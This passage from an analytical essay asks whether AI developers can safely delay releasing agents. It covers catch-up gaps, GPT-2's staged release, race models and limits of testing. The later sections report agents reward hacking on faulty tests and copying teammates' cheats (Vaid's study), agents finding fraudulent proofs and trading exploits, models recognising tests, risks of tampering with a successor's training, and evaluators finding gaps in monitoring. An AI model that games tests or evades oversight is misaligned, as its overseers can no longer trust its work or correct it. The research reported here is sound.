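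The gap in cybersecurity is longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is the most quoted source on gaps between companies. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He gives no data, and he was arguing that a six-week delay at Anthropic was substantial, which is true only if competitors are close.

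These numbers differ partly because they measure different abilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short security exercises but almost seven months behind on long attacks like the one above. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete and finds open models about 4.4 months behind.

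How far open models appear to lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test beforehand. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so a three-month gap on a well-known index may mean a longer one in ordinary use.

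The gap also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, Raschka's gap was 64 days. It grew to 93 because nobody released a better open-weight model in the following month. An average varies less, and Epoch AI's was four months between January and May 2026.

All of the open-weight estimates count from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka points out that the developers may have had equally good models in private before then. A developer can start studying a model as soon as it works, so the true lead could be longer than these estimates by however long the developer kept the model private.

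AISI thinks the gap has narrowed in cybersecurity, from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the gaps on one popular index and found that they would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

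### How much study time a delay buys

A developer that delays release to study a new agent has the capability to itself until it releases the agent or another developer catches up, whichever comes first. The table shows how long that is for three delays.

| Delay | If others catch up in 3 months | In 6½ months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Six months | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
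| Two years | 3 months | 6½ months | 12 months |

A six-week delay is safe under every assumption. A six-month delay works in full for a security capability that only open-weight developers are pursuing, but half of it is lost if another company is three months behind. Extending the delay from six months to two years adds no effective delay in the first column, two weeks in the second and six months in the third.

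Which column applies to a developer depends on how far behind its nearest competitor is. Several American companies are a few months apart, so the first column is usually the realistic one for a company acting alone. The last column would apply only if every American company waited together and the nearest Chinese company were a full year behind.

The table also assumes that the release doesn't affect how fast rivals work, but in practice they learn from it. According to Epoch AI, sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to help rivals reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

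Rivals can also collect a released model's answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Epoch AI reckons that distilling DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, takes only about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. It guesses that distillation lets a company use several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Even a company that understood a new model perfectly on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

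A developer that keeps its model private withholds this help. Suppose rivals would need nine months to match the agent by themselves, but only four months once they can use it. If the developer releases it immediately, rivals have their own version in four months. If it waits six weeks, they have one in about five and a half months, so they are delayed by the full six weeks. If it waits six months, rivals finish on their own in nine months, which gives the developer six months of study and another three before anyone matches it. If it waits two years, it gets nine months of study before rivals have their own version.

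In the extreme case where rivals can do nothing until they see the release, a two-year delay gives two full years of study. That assumption is obviously unrealistic for competitors such as OpenAI and Google, which have their own ideas and enormous numbers of chips. It is closer to the truth for smaller developers that rely on distillation.

It also suggests that the published gaps are a poor guide to what would happen if developers waited longer. Those gaps show how quickly others catch up when leading companies sell their best models soon after finishing them. Catching up with a model that others had never been able to use would presumably take longer, but nobody has measured this.

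A limited release falls in between. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to chosen security teams, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were making such restrictions pointless. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that a model with similarly strong abilities had arrived by September. By that judgment, catching up took about five months, slightly less than Barry's estimate. Uren was right that others would soon have the capability, but five months is long enough to fix a lot of software.

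### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short passage for several fairly coherent paragraphs. It was not an agent, and it was weak by today's standards. But OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and it planned to publish the parameters for anyone to download, which it could not undo. So it released GPT-2 in stages. On 14 February it published a paper on the method and a small version with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million on 20 August. OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

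OpenAI used the delay to study GPT-2, though many AI researchers thought the caution was overdone and some called it a publicity stunt. It gave four research groups early access. In a Cornell University study, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already published.

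Two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size on 22 August, without waiting for the last stage. They said it performed about as well. They had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and assembled their own collection of web pages following the description in OpenAI's paper. The computing cost about $50,000, which Google's free cloud credits covered. They argued that since others could do the same, publication would mainly help people trying to detect machine-written text.

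By the rule above, OpenAI's delay was 264 days and the catch-up time was 189. OpenAI therefore had just over six months before anyone else offered the full model, and for the last 11 weeks it was withholding a model that people could already download in nearly identical form. Gokaslan and Cohen had also learned a lot from the first release, since without the paper they would not have known which model to build or what to train it on.

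But they were not the first to succeed. Two days before they published, OpenAI reported that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2, and that none had publicly released a model of that size. Some were following a staged release like OpenAI's. Catching up took as long as 189 days partly because several groups that could have released a comparable model sooner chose not to. A rival that reaches a capability may still decide not to offer it, especially if the first developer has explained why it is waiting. This favours delay, and comparing benchmark scores can't reveal it.

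Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that the company's original training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000. In July 2024 he trained an equivalent model in 24 hours on eight rented chips for $672, and by January 2026 he had cut this to about three hours and $73. The price has therefore fallen nearly 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

That is much slower than the 13-fold fall in running costs. The cost of reproducing newer models may have fallen faster than it did for GPT-2. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a level of capability already reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The figures leave out closed models whose training computing is unknown, and the author accepts that including them could make the decline less steep. Developers of recent models can also train on the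 output of better ones, which nobody could do in 2019.

Even at the faster rate, the savings come only after somebody has reached a given level of capability. In 2019, two graduates with donated computing could match the world's best language model within about six months. A similar pair today could retrain GPT-2 in an hour or two, but they could not match a frontier agent until a company with many millions of dollars trained an equivalent model and published its parameters.

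## Does competition force developers to release agents early?

Catch-up time measures how soon a rival could release a similar agent, not whether it will. Several of the groups that replicated GPT-2 in 2019, for example, did not release their versions. People who doubt that anyone can delay agents expect competition to end such restraint, since a company that waits may lose its customers to a rival that releases sooner.

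### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

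A team receives 1 point if it wins and its AI works. Every team receives 0 after a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, each losing team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

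With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If there are two teams and they dislike each other half as much (*e* = 0.5), they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At *µ* = 2, the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

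| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous, and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team runs a 70% risk of disaster.

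Extra rivals can occasionally reduce the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Frontier developers publish their test scores and Epoch AI ranks their AI models on a single index, so their situation is probably closest to the bottom row of the table. In the theoretical model, they would be safer if they knew less about one another. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

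The model suits a race to a single invention that changes everything. It fits ordinary agents less well, because it has only one prize and a disaster harms every team equally. If a booking agent empties its users' bank accounts, its developer has to handle the refunds and legal claims, while its rivals may gain its customers. A company that rushes can therefore end up worse off than one that waits.

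### When releasing alone stops paying

A simpler example shows how much this matters. Two developers, A and B, have each finished an agent and must decide whether to release it now or study it first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs to A and B if releasing alone pays 4 | Payoffs to A and B if releasing alone pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
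| Release | Hold back | 4 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Hold back | Release | 0 and 4 | 0 and 2 |
| Release | Release | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If releasing alone is worth 4, A does better by releasing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to wait wouldn't help, because A would still get 4 by releasing and only 3 by waiting.

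Now suppose that faults, liability or lost trust cut the payoff from releasing alone to 2. If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by releasing, so it waits. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither developer gains by releasing first. But if A expects B to release, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting, so it releases too. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

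In a stag hunt, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore wait if *p* is above one half. If releasing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above two-thirds. If it were worth 3, A would have no reason to prefer waiting even if it were certain that B would wait.

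Waiting is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose there are five developers and waiting benefits them only if all five wait. For A to wait, it needs to believe there is a better than even chance that the other four all will. If those four decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to wait.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The clearest sign of pressure on a real developer came from Anthropic. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its models reached certain dangerous capabilities before it had the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not include that promise. The company now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry, which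 it won't commit to following alone.

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It wrote that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

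In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and developers have stronger models by the time such trials finish. The company added that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the strongest safeguards were more than any single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers the highest standard of security against model theft currently impossible.

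The old promise was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. They also note that the promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a capability threshold, since admitting it could be very expensive.

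So the change is weak evidence that competition has already forced a dangerous release. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons alone, in May 2025, at a reasonable cost. The change is better evidence of what Anthropic expects its rivals to do.

An appendix to the new policy lists two cases in which Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match their safety.

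A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to make the second promise, since it would gain most by releasing while the others were careful. Anthropic's promise makes sense for a developer in a stag hunt, which is willing to wait if it is confident that the others will. But Anthropic requires very high confidence, and warns that it will often lack the information to judge. The promise also covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

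The announcement itself may have made rivals less willing to wait. A critical blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In a stag hunt, a developer that says it won't wait alone gives the others a reason to expect it to rush, even if it strongly prefers that everyone wait.

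### How much waiting costs

The pressure to hurry may be greatest inside the companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research examine how developers are passing their own AI research to agents. They argue that as a company automates more steps, keeping people in charge of the remaining ones holds it back more. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole company instead of a single trade.

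Suppose a research project has ten stages that each take a person one day, and agents can do any stage almost instantly. Automating the first stage cuts the project from ten days to nine, making it 11% faster. Once the first eight are automated, automating the ninth cuts it from two days to one, doubling its speed. If the last stage is a person checking that the new model is safe, that check now takes up all the remaining time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

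Companies have already automated a good deal of AI research and development. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

These figures, which come from the companies' own disclosures, show that automation is moving fast. They don't show how much of the speed is due to competition, since a company with no rivals would also like its research to go twice as fast. Competition adds the fear that a small lead could become permanent if whoever has the best agents can use them to build even better ones. When a company uses agents internally, there are also no outside customers to complain or leave, so the payoff from rushing is less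 likely to fall from 4 to 2. A prisoner's dilemma therefore seems more likely here than in the market for booking agents.

The whole economy could also lose a lot without agents. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people work but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do people's jobs at least as well as they can and can copy itself. Across many simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grew on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large.

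The median advantage was 2.6 percentage points a year, below the average because a minority of simulations had explosive growth. If that advantage stayed constant, Agent World would be only about two-thirds larger than Tool World after twenty years. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations, mostly because Agent World had inefficient agents and too little computing power.

Sytsma assumes that the agents are already safe and that the transition causes no major costs, and describes the result as an upper bound on the economic gains. The safety assumption matters because careful study is one way agents might become safe. Sytsma also compares having agents with going without them for two decades. If Agent World's advantage were a steady 3.8 points, starting it six months late would leave the economy about 1.9% smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is a large sum for a whole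 country, but a small fraction of what it would lose by staying in Tool World. Sytsma also cites the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that gradual adoption of a technology that might cause a disaster can be the best policy, because it leaves time to learn about the risks.

Experts take the race seriously but don't treat it as unstoppable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The participants rated 24 risks. The risk that competition between developers or states would lead to the release of unsafe systems tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

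On average, the experts gave this competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to between 5% and 10% if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. But the same panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed, so competition doesn't stand out much from the others. The experts were also judging how much harm a race could do, not how strongly it pushes any one company to release an agent.

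### Businesses keep their agents under supervision

Some of the best evidence that developers can resist racing to release agents comes from their customers. Many businesses build their own agents on a frontier developer's model. If these businesses don't want agents that run for long periods without supervision, a developer gains less by being the first to sell one.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and concentrated on 86 whose systems were already in use or in trials. Among the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which used fixed sequences of tasks instead of letting the agent make its own plan. One agent that helps doctors obtain insurance approval always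 looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures but can't change the live system, so it writes a report for an engineer.

These teams were not especially worried about losing time to human checks, although Gwern's argument predicts that they would be. About two-thirds of the survey respondents who answered a question on speed could wait minutes or longer for an agent's response, and only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed one in real time. An agent that takes several minutes can still be ten times faster than a person doing the same job. Stock trading, where fractions of a second matter, is a poor guide to this kind of work.

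When asked about their biggest challenge, 38% of them chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. They kept their agents under supervision because the agents made mistakes that somebody would have to bear the consequences of, not mainly out of public spirit. This is the situation in which a developer that releases alone gets a payoff of 2.

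Whether companies will keep limiting their agents to a few steps depends on why the agents make mistakes. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think companies set these limits because the models aren't yet good enough for more. They gave models 150 customer-service tasks in a simulated online shop. In December 2025 even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. When a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", several weaker models searched for that name, found nothing because the database spelled it without a space, and reported that the shop didn't stock them.

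If Ritchie and colleagues are right, businesses will supervise agents less as the models improve, and models have improved a great deal since then. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate choice. Their data can't establish whether it will, because they collected it between April and November 2025, and partly through their professional networks. They also warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates.

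More recently, in the VentureBeat surveys reported by Plumb, the share of organisations allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 75% to 56% between July and August 2026, while the share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Experience of failures may help to explain this shift. Among respondents whose organisations test agents and other AI features before use, 61% said that at least one had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year.

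But the drop comes from trade-press surveys and is probably less meaningful than it looks. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members, and only 140 people answered in August. With a sample this small, chance could move the 56% by about nine points either way. The August group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, though the share fell among them too, from 88% to 61%. The surveys don't show what caused the change. Of the respondents at organisations with agents, 32% already let some low-risk agents make changes without review.

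Bengio and colleagues report that AI adoption has been rapid, though highly uneven, with at least 700 million people using leading AI systems each week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures cover AI in general, so they don't show how much freedom people give to agents. Bengio and colleagues also warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, which is one way an early release could backfire.

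### Can companies compete on safety?

Competition might even encourage care if customers punish unreliable agents. The best-known version of this idea comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top", but accepts that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom. He says that if the companies slowed down together, they could make their models safer without losing any commercial advantage, which would make mutual restraint the best outcome for all of them.

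Amodei's main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

Williams and Freund provide some independent support for this. They count 11 other companies that have adopted similar safety policies since Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, and these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a policy costs a company much less than holding back a product. Job candidates can easily find out whether a company has such a policy, but would struggle to tell whether it tested its latest agent for two months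 or four. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, but says it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages everyone else to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also doubts that Anthropic needs to be first, since Amodei accepts that a company can also lead by example from second place. He likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic.

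Karpf shares Amodei's fear of a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Slowing down would therefore cost the company a great deal, so even if Amodei is sincere, outsiders have good reason to want more than its assurances.

Legal liability could discourage developers from releasing faulty agents early, without relying on their good intentions, by making them pay for the harm those agents cause. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it is not enough. Its limits are clearest with the largest risks. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it about equally from risking an accident that would bankrupt it and from risking one that would do a hundred times as much damage.

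## What can be learned before general release, and what only afterwards?

A developer that holds an agent back, out of caution or fear of lawsuits, can test it in an artificial setting, let its own staff work with it, or lend it to chosen customers before selling it to everyone and watching what happens. Each step exposes more people to the agent's faults, but some faults only become visible at the later steps.

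Part of the reason is that it takes many tasks to catch a rare failure. If an agent fails once in every *N* tasks, a study needs about 3*N* tasks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, because the chance of seeing none is (1 − 1/*N*)³ᴺ, or about 5%. The table applies this rule to six weeks of each kind of study. The numbers are invented, except for the roughly 35 million weekly users of OpenAI's two agent products. Each employee or chosen customer is assumed to set ten tasks per working day, and each member of the public one task per week.

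| Form of study | Tasks in six weeks | Rarest failure it would probably catch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Internal use by 2,000 employees | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Limited release to 500 customers | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| General release to 35 million people | 210 million | 1 in 70 million |

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 3% chance of appearing in the closed test, but it would occur about 350 times a week after general release.

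The table is based on the assumption that somebody notices every failure. That is reasonable in a closed test, where a program can check each run, but much less so once customers are using the agent. A customer will complain if the agent books a hotel for the wrong month, but may never learn that it sent their card number to a stranger.

### What closed tests miss

A frontier developer could afford to run many more tests. At $12.50 a task, the price of Opus 4.5 on the UK institute's shorter security exercises, 300,000 runs would cost $3.75 million. People can't read all the results, so developers automate much of the reading too. Anthropic's testing tool Petri uses one agent to invent situations and play them out with the model under test. Other models then score the transcripts and pass the worst ones to people.

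Thinking of the right situations to test is harder. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), points out that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in new circumstances. He adds that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Suppose the holiday agent falls for a fake airline page. Its developer trains it on a hundred such pages, tests it on the same hundred and gets a perfect score. The agent may have learned to distrust strangers who ask for card numbers, or only to recognise those pages. To find out which, the developer needs to test it on fake pages that weren't used in the training.

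More weeks of testing also won't help if the model recognises the test.

Most tests also cover only one agent at a time. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that such tests can mislead because a group's size can change how its members behave. Businesses increasingly run agents in teams that share files and build on one another's work, so this limitation matters more than it did when each user had a single chatbot.

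### When agents see one another's work

The most detailed evidence on groups of agents comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a study of how agents cheat on programming tasks. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each one in advance. Each session in which a model submitted work counts as one agent, and sessions in later rounds count separately.

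Each agent received a programming problem with a test in which one expected answer was wrong, so any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test cases, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents that cheated wrote code to return the wrong answer for the faulty test case.

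When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's last submission and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

But a third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file did. A developer could easily put a sentence like that in a product without thinking of it as a safety decision.

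Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the file also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the system accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

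Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

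The effect varied a lot between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are immune.

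It is also unclear how long the habit lasts. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule.

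The experiments are somewhat contrived, because honest code could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show how cheating can spread once it has begun, but not how often it begins in ordinary work. Cheating arose less artificially in a run of 100 agents at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that agents meant to prove theorems found fraudulent proofs in a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof it accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws a more cautious conclusion from a real incident in which OpenAI's agents traded exploits on a message board. It suggests that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuading.

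The gap between 7% and 94% is the important result for a developer deciding how long to test, because another month of testing single agents would have measured the 7% more precisely without revealing the 94%. Vaid found the 94% rate in a closed experiment that put nobody at risk, so discovering this failure didn't require a general release. Interactions between different companies' agents are harder to study in advance, because each company would have to let the others test a product it may want to keep secret.

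### Internal use and embedded evaluators

When a developer's own staff use a new agent, they give it real work, which can last for days, and they can report anything odd directly to the people who trained the model. But the tasks are mostly programming and office work at a technology company. Employees are also unlikely to try to steal from the company through the agent, though some outside users would.

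Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control of a model may arise during internal use, for instance if the model tampers with the training of its successor. An outsider who tests only the finished model shortly before its release would be too late to catch this. Apollo adds that the danger often depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to alarms. Testing the model through its public interface reveals almost nothing about either.

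The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's work as an employee. Amodei proposes that a team of them check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to this in September 2026. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had opened its systems to METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz lists embedded evaluators among the principles Amodei now wants in legislation.

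OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access, and in November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

Under one of the agreements, six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. They will also study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would spot it. Apollo may also publish the conditions it worked under, which matters because a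 report that finds no problems means little if readers don't know what the staff were unable to see.

Researchers with inside access have already found problems. METR reports that in three weeks, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarises a larger METR study of four companies, which found that models had the means to start small unauthorised operations inside all four, though they were still very bad at parts of the job.

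GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. They would first examine how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. The paper also calls for a clear procedure for raising the alarm. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or staff, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the field's growth, but this warning is about how its own efforts could fail.

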